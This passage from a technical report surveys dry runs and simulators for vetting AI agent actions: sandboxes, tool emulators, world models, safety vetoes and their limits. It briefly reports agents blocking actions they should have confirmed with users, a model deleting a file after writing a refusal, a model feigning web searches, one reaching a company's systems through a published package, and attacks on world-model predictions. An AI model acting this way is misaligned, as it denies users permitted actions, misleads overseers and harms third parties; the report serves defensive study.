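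2. Cut that system off from the real network and passwords, and replace outside services with stand-ins.
3. Run the action and compare the system before and after.
4. Discard the copy.

People usually call a permanent copy of this kind a *staging system*. They also call an isolated copy a *sandbox*, although the sandbox in Codex holds real files. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends isolating the files, network and credentials and emulating outside services before giving an agent access to real tools.

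If the copy includes the mailing program and a stand-in mail server, the trial produces the email itself. The reviewer might read "we have erased all your data" and realise that this would alarm a customer who still has an account. The broken report shows up only if the copy includes the finance team's software and somebody runs the report after the deletion. Someone who doesn't know that the report needs the old orders would have no reason to run it, so it helps to run all the regular jobs on the copy in every trial.

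A trial on a copy shows what the action did to the copy. Whether it would do the same to the real system depends on how closely the two match. Still, running a command can correct a mistaken reading of it. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that call tools, replayed their stored calls on a representative system to see what changed. In one example, a call filters job candidates by a field that no candidate record contains, so it looks harmful but does nothing. Reading alone can also miss harm, as when a model writes a careful refusal and then deletes a file anyway.

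Setting up the copy is the main burden. At 200 megabytes a second, copying a 500-gigabyte database takes about 42 minutes. A snapshot that shares unchanged data with the original can be ready within seconds, but somebody still has to maintain the surrounding programs and protect the personal data in the copy.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's developer kits include an isolated environment with its own files, command line and snapshots, while Anthropic and AWS customers must provide their own environment for comparable tools.

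For files, the results of the trial can be kept. The YoloFS filesystem described earlier keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the action and risk a different result.

### A language model in place of the tools

Building working copies of dozens of services takes a lot of programming. ToolEmu, a test system from 2024, avoided this by having GPT-4 imitate the tools. When an agent called a tool, GPT-4 received the tool's description, the call and the history so far, and wrote a reply the tool might give. The agent carried on as if the reply were real, and at the end another model graded its behaviour. In one version, GPT-4 also made up circumstances in which the agent was more likely to do harm.

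According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu covered 311 tools and 144 test cases. Setting up a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Human raters judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified were genuine risks. The other 31.2%, which the survey calls a false positive rate, is a share of the reported failures rather than of harmless actions. Neither percentage shows how many genuine failures ToolEmu missed.

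In the example, an emulator of this kind has no access to the database, so it would report a plausible number of deleted orders, such as 850. It might mention an email if the tool's description mentioned notifications. It would have no information about the finance report, but might well generate some other problem. The trial could show whether the agent tells its user about an unexpected email, but not whether this command would send one.

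The result therefore doesn't guarantee anything about any particular system. But the method works for any tool with a written description, and it requires one model call for each tool call.

Newer tests rely less on invented results. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), simulated tools keep a record of the environment in memory and update it after each call, without contacting real services. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) builds a starting state through the services' own interfaces, lets the agent act, and uses a fixed script to check whether a particular violation occurred. Such a script can check whether a file is gone without judging whether the agent's account sounds right.

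OpenAI has kept the language model but given it more to work with. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulated the work of coding agents inside the company. They gave the model that imitated the tools four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that it could give the same answer to the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands;
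- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, another model saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and was asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With all four aids, the simulated results were hard to tell from real ones, but they could still be incorrect.

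With such aids, the simulator in the example could look up the 1,200 orders, and past records might show that deletions usually lead to emails. The simulator would probably still miss the damage to the report, unless an earlier deletion had broken the report and somebody had recorded the cause.

### Looking ahead with a world model

A world model can also be a language model. An agent uses it to predict the results of several actions, then carries out one of them and continues from the real result, whereas in ToolEmu the whole session continued from the invented reply.

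Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call the basic pattern "propose–simulate–score". An early system for web agents, WebDreamer, shows how it works. As Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe it, the agent goes through these steps before each action:

1. A language model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
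2. The world model describes how each remaining action would change the page.
3. To look further ahead, a language model imagines a next action on the predicted page, and the world model predicts again.
4. A scoring model gives each imagined sequence 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. The software averages the scores over several simulations.
5. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks at the real page and starts again.

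In the example, the agent might compare deleting the orders, moving them to an archive, and asking the user what "old" means. A world model that captures how companies usually work could predict that a deletion may trigger an email and that another team may still need the figures. A world model is the only one of the four kinds that might produce a warning about the report even if nobody has copied it or recorded a similar failure. But the warning would be general and could equally appear for a company with no such report. And the model could fail to predict that archiving the orders would break the report too.

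Such forecasts are not guaranteed to be right. The number of predictions needed depends on how far ahead the agent looks and how many choices it considers at each step. Following three actions for four steps each takes 12 predictions. If the agent considers three new choices at every step, it takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81, or 120.

Gu and colleagues found that simulating one step ahead worked best. On one set of test websites, this raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 17.6% to 23.6%. An agent that explored by clicking on the websites themselves, and reset them to go back, completed 26.2%, but an agent can't reset a real shop after placing an order. Depending on the website, tasks took an average of 68 to 88 seconds without simulation, 179 to 234 seconds with WebDreamer, and 749 to 972 seconds with real exploration.

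Li and colleagues describe many newer systems, some of which predict things other than web pages:

| System | What it predicts | What the agent does with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SimuRA (2025) | Summaries of future states while browsing | Compares high-level actions before choosing one |
| R-WoM (2026) | Several steps of computer use, with the help of tutorials that it looks up | Compares plans, usefully for up to three steps |
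| CUWM (2026) | The changes on a screen in words, then the new screen as an image | Picks the action whose predicted screen best fits the goal |
| SWE-World (2026) | The test report for a proposed code change | Picks the best change before running the slower real tests |
| FOREAGENT (2026) | Which of two machine-learning programs will do better | Avoids training runs that would take hours |

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers more kinds of environment than any of these. A single model predicts the output of terminals, programming tools, search engines, other software tools, websites, phones and desktop computers. The team trained it on more than ten million recorded interactions and uses it mainly to train other agents rather than to check their actions.

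### Testing, planning and vetoing

People use simulations to test an agent before release, to help it plan, and to veto particular actions. A simulator can work well for one of these uses and badly for another, because each depends on a different kind of accuracy.

A test before release estimates how often an agent misbehaves over many cases, so individual simulated results can be wrong as long as the overall rate is about right. In another part of their study, Williams and colleagues gave unreleased versions of ChatGPT's models the beginnings of real conversations and used the new responses to forecast rates of misbehaviour. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed substantially, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. But one kind, in which the model used its browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common after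 release as predicted.

Even a perfect simulation would probably miss very rare failures. If a catastrophe happens once in ten million conversations, there is only about a 10% chance of it appearing in one million simulated conversations. A good test result also doesn't show whether a particular deletion that an agent proposes is safe.

For planning, the simulator mainly needs to rank the options correctly. Suppose three actions carry true risks of 1%, 2% and 3%, and a simulator estimates them at 10%, 20% and 30%. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate still chooses the safest one. But a veto that blocks anything estimated above 5% would block all three, even though their true risks are all below that limit. A simulator could also correctly identify the best of three actions when all of them are too dangerous to carry out.

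Better planning in one respect can also come with worse overall results. In *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026), agents planned 24 tasks using simulated tool results and then carried out the finished plans. The score for choosing suitable tools and arguments rose from 36.4 to as much as 60.3 out of 100, and every real tool call succeeded, compared with 78% without simulation. Yet the score for fulfilling the task fell from 46.8 to between 31.4 and 38.5. One likely reason is that the agent without simulation could react to real results as it worked, while the others couldn't revise their plans.

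Training shows even more clearly that a simulation can be useful without being true. The Qwen team had agents practise searching in a world where all the facts were invented, and the agents got better at real searches. The invented facts even helped, because the agents couldn't answer from memory and had to search. Invented facts would be useless, however, in a simulation used to decide whether to veto an action.

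Vetoing an action works only if the verdict is correct and the agent responds sensibly to it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades Python to get a program running. The program then works, but the upgrade breaks other services that need the old version. In SafePred, a world model predicts an action's immediate and later effects and compares them with written safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the software sends the action back with an explanation, and the agent tries again. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97% on two sets of tests.

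*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader study, found much less consistent benefits. It tested four models as agents, with and without a world model that could block their actions. On office-type tasks, the world model raised all four agents' safety scores, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one agent, from 20% to 33%, and fell for the other three. When agents could choose whether to consult the world model, safety scores on the office tasks fell for two of the four.

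Zhao and colleagues then changed the predictions that one of the agents received from the world model. Replacing them with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered the task completion score by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score doesn't show that the predictions were good.

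They also replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a separate sandbox. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and the agent still broke rules later in some tasks. A correct result for one step doesn't protect later steps if the agent ignores what the result implies for them.

### When is a dry run cheap enough to make for every action?

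Let c be the cost of a dry run and L the loss from a dangerous action. As before, q is the share of actions that are dangerous and m is the miss rate. If f is the false alarm rate and F the cost of a false alarm, a dry run is worth making for every action when:

c < q(1 − m)L − (1 − q)fF

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and would cost $1,000, a dry run catches half of these, and 2% of harmless actions set off a false alarm that costs $5 of somebody's time. The dry run then saves an average of 50 cents per action and loses about 10 cents to false alarms, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than about 40 cents to run. If a dangerous action would cost only $100, the saving falls to 5 cents, and even a free dry run would lose about 5 cents per action.

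Simulation with a large language model can require a lot of computation and time by this standard. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the veto multiplied the text that the models processed per task by 6.3 on office tasks and by 3.2 on household tasks. In MCP-Cosmos, the most computationally demanding form of simulation increased the text processed about sixfold. WebDreamer added roughly 25 seconds to each action, which would add about 69 hours over 10,000 actions.

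A much smaller model can do the check in a fraction of the time if it doesn't have to describe the future in words. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one that keeps a compact numerical summary of the session and updates it with each proposed action. From the predicted next summary, it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps, such as finding an internal file, moving it to a shared folder and creating a public link. The software then lets the action run, holds it or blocks it.

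This takes 25 milliseconds per action on average, or about four minutes for 10,000 actions, which is fast enough to check every one. However, the agents reached a safety rate of only 73% when the system ran alongside them. The scores also don't show a reviewer what would happen, so they can't replace a list of deleted orders or the text of an email.

It therefore makes sense to run the quick checks on every action and use the results to decide which actions need a slower trial. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, trying each of those on a copy for two minutes would take 2 hours and 40 minutes of machine time per 10,000 actions, and several trials could run at once. In the example, the agent's software could start with a transaction that it rolls back, which should take well under a second. If it found an entry in the email queue, that would be a good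 reason to repeat the deletion on a copy that includes the mailing program, because nobody can take back a sent email.

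## How accurate must a simulation be to support a safety decision?

Small errors matter much more when a dry run covers a long series of actions than when it covers only one. If a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98 and its errors are independent, it predicts all n steps correctly with probability 0.98^n.

| Steps predicted | Chance that all are right | Accuracy per step needed for a 90% chance |
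|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 36% | 99.8% |

Real errors are rarely independent. After one mistake, the simulator predicts the next step from a situation that doesn't exist, so further mistakes become more likely. But many mistakes are harmless. A simulator can get the wording of a confirmation page wrong and still correctly predict that the order goes through.

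An agent can avoid much of the buildup of prediction error by predicting one step, acting, and then checking the real result. This doesn't help with harm that appears late. If upgrading Python breaks another service ten steps later, a one-step prediction won't show it, and a ten-step prediction that is 98% accurate at each step is entirely right only 82% of the time.

### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* is a theorem that limits how far off a simulator can be over a whole task, given how far off it can be at each step. It comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In words, if a simulator is nearly right about the reward and the next state at every step, then it is also nearly right about the total reward that a given way of acting will earn, but the possible error grows quickly with the length of the task. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal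 Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this formula for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

- V is the average total reward that the agent would earn from some starting point in the real environment, with later rewards counting for less. V̂ is the same quantity in the simulator.
- γ, the *discount factor*, is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier. The number 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter. A γ of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 steps.
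- ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for any step.
- ε_T is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, added up over all possible states. If the simulator moves 2% of the probability from the right state to a wrong one, ε_T is 0.04, because one state loses two percentage points and another gains two.

The second term contains the square of the effective horizon, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the term. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in predicting the next state therefore matter more over long tasks than errors in predicting rewards.

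Lobel and Parr show that the formula is too pessimistic for long tasks. It allows the simulator to misplace a fresh 2% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. They derive the tightest possible bound instead. With ε_T at 0.04 and no error in the rewards, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible V | Largest error under the original lemma | Largest error under the tighter bound |
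|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 20 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| 50 steps | 50 | 49 | 24.7 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 198 | 66.4 |

At 100 steps, the original lemma is useless because it allows an error of 198 in a quantity that can't exceed 100. The tighter bound still allows the simulator to be wrong by two thirds.

The proof also gives a version of the earlier arithmetic that doesn't assume errors are independent. If the simulator misplaces at most 2% of the probability at any step, the real and predicted probabilities overlap by at least 0.98^t after t steps, or about 67% after 20 steps.

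These are worst cases, and a typical simulator may do much better. But ε_T is the largest error across all situations and actions, and nobody can measure that for a company's whole computer system. Tests usually measure average accuracy on a sample, but the lemma requires the largest error.

### Averages and rare disasters

The lemma concerns average results, but a safety decision often depends on one unlikely outcome. Suppose an action saves $10 worth of work, but one time in 1,000 it destroys data worth $1 million. A simulator that leaves out this loss assigns only 0.1% of the probability incorrectly, far less than the 2% in the example above. Yet it predicts an average gain of $10, when the true average is a loss of about $990.

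This doesn't contradict the lemma, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1. For larger amounts, the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible reward, as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states explicitly in its version. With $1 million at stake and up to 2% of the probability misplaced, the predicted average for a single action could be wrong by $20,000, so the bound is too loose to help in deciding on an action worth $10.

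A simulation can predict the average outcome correctly and still be misleading about risk. A guaranteed loss of $1,000 has the same average as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million, but a small company might survive losing $1,000 and not $1 million. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a model good enough to find the plan with the best average result may not be good enough for planning that accounts for risk.

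### How far ahead can language models predict?

Accuracy also falls over longer stretches in experiments with language models as simulators. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old models. In one test, the model was given a web page and an action, and had to choose between the real next page and the most similar other page from the same session. The models were right 77% to 86% of the time. Guessing alone would score about 50%, so a model could score 86% by recognising the right page in only 72% of cases and guessing in the rest.

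In another test, the models wrote a whole procedure for a task, and a language model checked it against the documentation for the relevant website or program. Only 50% to 65% of the procedures matched, but 85% to 95% did when the models could look up documentation first.

Part of this improvement is unsurprising, because the models could now read the kind of text that the judge used as its answer key. But it also suggests that the models made many of their errors because they didn't know how a particular program works. In one task, the agent had to insert a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. It lost track of the cursor and got stuck when it had no documentation, but after reading a tutorial it used the program's "Insert Image" command and the cursor stayed in place.

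Looking up documentation also made it worthwhile to predict further ahead, though only by about one step. Mei and colleagues varied the number of steps that agents simulated before acting. With WebDreamer, which has no documentation, success levelled off or fell beyond two steps. With documentation it peaked at about three. Here are the shares of tasks that agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed:

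| Method | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither simulation nor documentation | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Documentation only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Simulation only (WebDreamer) | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Simulation with documentation | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On the desktop tasks, documentation helped only in combination with simulation. On the web tasks, it provided most of the improvement by itself.

Documentation isn't always available, so for other desktop tasks the researchers generated about 1,300 tutorials from recordings of earlier sessions. Using these tutorials, simulation raised the success rate of the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 45.8% to 49.3%. All these results measure whether agents finish tasks. Tutorials cover how to delete a customer's orders, but not the fact that one company's finance report depends on those orders.

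### Do agents make good use of accurate predictions?

An accurate simulator can still fail to improve an agent's decisions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. Nine models that can interpret images played two grid games, found their way around a simulated home and controlled a simulated robot arm. Before making any move, they could try it in a practically perfect simulator, an exact clone of the environment. In one of the games, the clone would show whether the next step led into a hole in the ice.

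| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to the simulator, two did slightly better and one did the same. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average success in all four kinds of task.

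The models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator available as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of the questions. Access to it hardly changed any model's accuracy.

Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Some agents kept revising their plans after each prediction without making progress. Others asked the simulator a vague question and misread the ambiguous answer, or tested a single guess instead of comparing several. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could make the agent more confident in it. The researchers had GPT-4o help them sort the failures, so the categories are approximate. Agents that simulated more often succeeded less often, but this may be partly because they simulated more when they were already confused.

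The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) concludes from these findings that the central problems are when to simulate and how to use the result. A newer study, *WM-R1* (Han and Qian, 2026), suggests that training can help with both. Han and Qian trained a small model to operate Android phones, using a world model in place of the phone. While reasoning about its next action, the agent could request a predicted screenshot from the world model. In one example, the prediction showed that a tap would miss the search bar, so the agent moved the tap to the left and checked again before acting.

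The original model completed 22.4% of a set of phone tasks. Adding a simulator without training raised this to 28.7%, and training with the simulator raised it to 39.8%. During training, the agent went from about 4.2 simulations per task to about 1.8 and increasingly saved them for actions with uncertain results.

This makes the limitation in the earlier results look less permanent, but the training didn't target safety. Simulating less than average increased the agent's reward when it succeeded and its penalty when it failed. An agent trained this way learns to skip simulations that seldom affect whether it finishes the task. The training gives it no reason to check for rare, dangerous side effects that don't stop it from finishing.

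For safety, it is therefore better if the surrounding software makes the dry run, whether or not the agent would have chosen to.

### Safety sufficiency

A prediction can also be correct and still omit what matters for the decision. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent about to install a software update from an unverified third-party source. The world model predicts that the update will install successfully. That is probably correct, but the prediction leaves out the fact that the source is unverified, so a check that relies on the prediction would allow the installation.

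Hu and colleagues call the missing property *safety sufficiency*. A prediction is safety-sufficient if it preserves and presents the information needed to decide correctly, under the applicable rules, whether to allow an action, ask the user or block it. Asking is right when the user could settle the matter, for example by confirming a payment, while an action that the rules forbid whatever the user answers should be blocked.

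The SafeWebWorld test has 3,000 cases for evaluating models. Each case gives the model the user's task, the rules, the current web page and a proposed action. The model has to predict what the action would do, name any evidence of danger, and decide whether to allow the action (correct in 600 cases), ask (409) or block it (1,991). The dangers are planted instructions, unauthorised payments or permissions, malicious downloads, phishing and data leaks.

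#### Plausible predictions

The researchers collected one prediction from each of ten open models for 300 of the cases. Human reviewers, with help from AI, judged 86.1% of these 3,000 predictions plausible. Predictions about dangerous actions were plausible about as often (86.5%) as predictions about harmless ones (84.5%), so a plausible prediction did not indicate that an action was safe.

The same models did badly at naming the evidence of danger. Their answers contained an average of 23% to 38% of the words in the reference answer, depending on the model. This measure is crude because a correct answer in different words scores poorly. The reviewers also didn't record which predictions left out a decisive fact, so the share of plausible predictions that were insufficient is unknown.

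Another experiment tested more directly what a prediction leaves out. Two small models made the decisions again, using the original facts, the predicted result, or both. Accuracy is averaged over the three kinds of decision, so guessing would give about 33%.

| Information given | Llama: dangerous actions allowed | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: dangerous actions allowed | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
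| Original facts | 0% | 90% | 0% | 67% |
| Predicted result | 16% | 54% | 1.8% | 61% |
| Both | 0.8% | 75% | 0% | 67% |

Given only the predicted result, the Llama model allowed 384 of the 2,400 dangerous actions. Its decisions were also worse when it was given the prediction and the original facts than when it was given the facts alone. Adding the prediction to the facts made almost no difference to Qwen's decisions. A reviewer who sees a prediction should therefore always see the original facts too, and it is worth testing whether the prediction helps at all.

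#### A model that never asked

WebSynthesis, a world model for websites, allowed two of the 2,400 dangerous actions (0.08%) and 598 of the 600 harmless ones. But it never asked the user anything, and it blocked all 409 actions for which it should have asked, along with nearly all of those that the rules prohibited.

Blocking is the safer mistake in such cases, but it means a user entitled to make a payment never gets the chance to confirm it. Users who often run into this may well switch the check off.

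Larger commercial models made the more dangerous mistake more often. On the 300 shared cases, GPT-5.6 allowed 11% of the dangerous actions and Claude Opus 4.8 allowed 13%. GPT-5.6 asked in only 15% of the cases where it should have, and Claude Opus 4.8 in only 5%. The instructions and settings varied between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

#### Training on security evidence

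If models overlook the evidence of danger, an obvious remedy is to train them to report it. Hu and colleagues did this with the two small models:

| Model | Words of the evidence reproduced | Asked when it should | Blocked when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 23% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama, after | 88% | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen, before | 29% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Qwen, after | 93% | 26% | 98% |

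Both models became much better at reporting the evidence and afterwards allowed almost no dangerous actions. But the Llama model almost stopped asking and blocked actions instead. Most of this change came in a training stage before the final round. Qwen had hardly ever asked to begin with, and it improved somewhat.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The Llama model nearly always gave "block" a higher probability than "ask", but its probability for "ask" relative to "block" still tended to be higher in the cases where asking was right. On a separate set of 1,000 cases, the researchers adjusted how the three probabilities translate into a decision, without retraining the model, and accuracy rose from 66% to 95%.

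Despite that 95%, the adjusted model did poorly on another test, made up of 30 sets of three nearly identical cases. Within each set, only the rule or the state of the user's authorisation changed, so that the right decision was to allow in one case, ask in another and block in the third. The adjusted model got all three right in 13% of the sets, compared with 73% for the Llama model before any of this training. The adjusted model had probably learned which kinds of danger usually call for a question, but not to check what the user had authorised.

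More than half of the test cases were artificial, and no agent acted on a live website, so SafeWebWorld can't show how often such mistakes happen in practice. But it gives good reason to test predictions, evidence and decisions separately, because a model can improve at one and get worse at another.

### Which errors matter?

A simulator can be useful for a safety decision as long as it reproduces the dangerous consequences of an agent's actions, even if it gets much else wrong. Accuracy about everything else does not make up for leaving those consequences out.

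Suppose two simulators predict the effects of the command that deletes a customer's old orders. The first predicts 850 deletions when the command would delete 1,200, and gets the running time and confirmation message wrong, but it correctly predicts an email telling the customer that the company has erased their data. The second gets the number, time and message right but omits the email. Only the first gives a reviewer a reason to stop the command, even though it makes more mistakes.

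Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a simulator when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. A simulator that always predicts a harmless result is 99.9% accurate but misses all ten. A simulator that correctly predicts all ten harms, but also wrongly predicts harm from 100 other actions, is less accurate, at 99%.

No single level of accuracy makes a simulator good enough. Developers need to test it on actions with known dangerous consequences and measure its miss rate and false alarm rate, as they would for any other check. The test should include harms that appear several steps later, since those are the hardest to predict. A miss rate measured in ordinary use may also be too optimistic, because attackers can manipulate a world model's predictions, as Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues show in *False Prophets* (2026).

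## What can a simulation not contain?

Even a simulation that makes no prediction errors and follows the same rules as the real system can be misleading. The real system may have changed by the time the action runs, or the action may affect something outside the simulation. People react to what an agent does, and an agent that thinks it is being tested may behave differently. Sometimes the agent or its user mistakes the live system for the simulation.

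### The real system changes after the trial

This problem is easy to measure in cryptocurrency wallets, the programs people use to hold and send digital money. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep identical by applying the same transactions in the same order. Its rules and contents are public, so a wallet can run a proposed transaction on a copy of the current ledger and show the user which balances would change. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) calls these previews the last layer of defence before an agent's transaction becomes irreversible.

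But the transaction then has to wait for a place in a *block*, the batch in which the network processes transactions, and other transactions may go first. Suppose the preview shows that $1,000 will buy 500 tokens. If somebody else's large purchase goes first and raises the price by 10%, the same $1,000 buys about 455. The preview was correct for the ledger as it stood before that purchase. Persson (2024), in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, lists two further reasons a preview may not match the result: randomness, and programs on the ledger that behave differently in a simulation. Hu, He and Wang (2025), in *WalletProbe*, add that previews are inherently limited when a result depends on details such as the time of execution.

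Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, measured how much the delay matters. They reran transactions from September 2025 on slightly older versions of the ledger, for both Ethereum and Base, a faster network built on top of Ethereum. The table shows how often a rerun transaction wrote the same value as the original, counting only the entries that both wrote to.

| Ledger used for the trial | Ethereum: same value | Base: same value |
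|---|---|---|
| Start of the same block | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| 5 blocks older (about 1 minute on Ethereum, 10 seconds on Base) | 65.3% | 50.6% |
| 20 blocks older (about 4 minutes on Ethereum, 40 seconds on Base) | 59.6% | 43.1% |

In the first row, only the earlier transactions in the same block separate the trial from the real execution. Many of the differences are probably harmless, such as a slightly different balance. Automated traders also account for much of the activity on Base, and their transactions depend heavily on current prices. Simple payments are much more predictable. The estimated computation they needed varied with the age of the ledger for 3% of them on Ethereum and almost none on Base.

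The remedy is to let an action run only if the conditions of the trial still hold. The strictest version requires that nothing relevant has changed. If relevant changes happen at random, once every T seconds on average, the chance of no change within t seconds is e^(−t/T). With an average of one change a minute, the chance that the tested state is still current is 58% after a 33-second review, but only about 0.1% after a 6.6-minute wait for a busy reviewer. Waiting for a person to approve a dry run therefore makes its result more likely to be out of date, so the software should check the result again after the approval.

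If a command is conditional on its outcome, harmless changes to the data don't block it. In the deletion example, the database could complete the command only if it removes exactly 1,200 orders and adds nothing to the email queue. A new order from the same customer wouldn't stop the deletion. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for Ethereum. A wallet could attach a check that runs after the rest of the transaction and reads the changes in balances, stored data and program code. If the check fails, the network discards the transaction's effects. The user still pays the fee, since otherwise anybody could make the network do unlimited work for free.

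The proposal is still a draft, and somebody would have to choose conditions strict enough to stop bad transactions without blocking good ones. The check is also limited to what the ledger records. A user may receive exactly the 500 tokens promised and still find that nobody wants to buy them.

### The action reaches something outside the copy

Testers cut a simulation off from the real network, so it doesn't show effects on other people's systems. They may not know which of those systems to include. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on the real public registry for Python software. In the roughly one hour it was available, 15 systems installed it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs packages to check them for malware.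 The model ended up with access to some of that company's systems, although it hadn't known the company existed. A simulated copy of the registry would have shown the package being listed, but not the scanner installing it.

Permissions may also prevent an action from running on the copy at all. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies organisations whose members vote on proposals that software then carries out on a blockchain. Simulating a proposal directly often fails, because the software accepts it only from an account with the right role or only after a successful vote. A tester could give the simulation an administrator's powers, but the trial would then skip the checks that the real proposal has to pass. The researchers instead simulate the whole voting procedure for each proposal.

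The simulated environment can be the largest source of error in a forecast. Williams and colleagues' simulation underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21. To find the cause, they reran GPT-5.4 on the beginnings of its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the environment. With a perfectly matched environment, the largest error for that model would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a fault in how they generated the responses, which they have since fixed, rather than a missing outside service.

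Giving the copy read-only access to real services, as OpenAI did in its simulations of coding agents, fills in some of what is missing. The simulation can then show that a supplier has 40 chairs in stock, but not whether the supplier would accept an order for 30 or what the supplier's software would do next, because finding out requires placing the order.

### People respond

Developers often test customer-service agents on customers played by another language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic this is by having 451 people take the place of the simulated customers. They played airline or shop customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a common test of agents, and the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, served everyone. An agent passes a τ-bench task if the database ends up exactly as the answer key requires and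 the customer has received the necessary information (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with real people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, passing up to 77.8%. Testing with the easiest simulated customers therefore understated its failure rate by nearly two-fifths (22.2%, compared with 36.4% with people).

The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all the details at once, whereas a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah" and leave the agent to ask for the rest. Among people's messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. People were also more likely to accuse the agent of being ridiculous, while the models changed the subject. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, except among OpenAI's, and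 giving one model better instructions to correct its behaviour made it less like people overall.

People also often disagreed with the automatic scoring. They considered 70.6% of the interactions it marked as failures successful, and a third of those it marked as passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants were playing a role, and a customer who has really missed a flight may be less patient. The study also measured whether the agent completed tasks, not whether it did harm, so it doesn't show whether real customers are more likely than simulated ones to talk an agent into an improper refund.

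A simulation can also leave out how markets and other agents respond to an agent's actions. If an agent tests a plan to sell a million shares on last month's prices, its simulated sales will never lower the price, because recorded prices are fixed. And if a thousand agents use the same simulator to find the quietest delivery slot, they may all book the same one and make it busy.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to see whether the conclusions hold. This is much cheaper than using people throughout, but a small group can't show how a market or a large customer base will adapt once everybody is dealing with the agent.

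### The agent recognises a test

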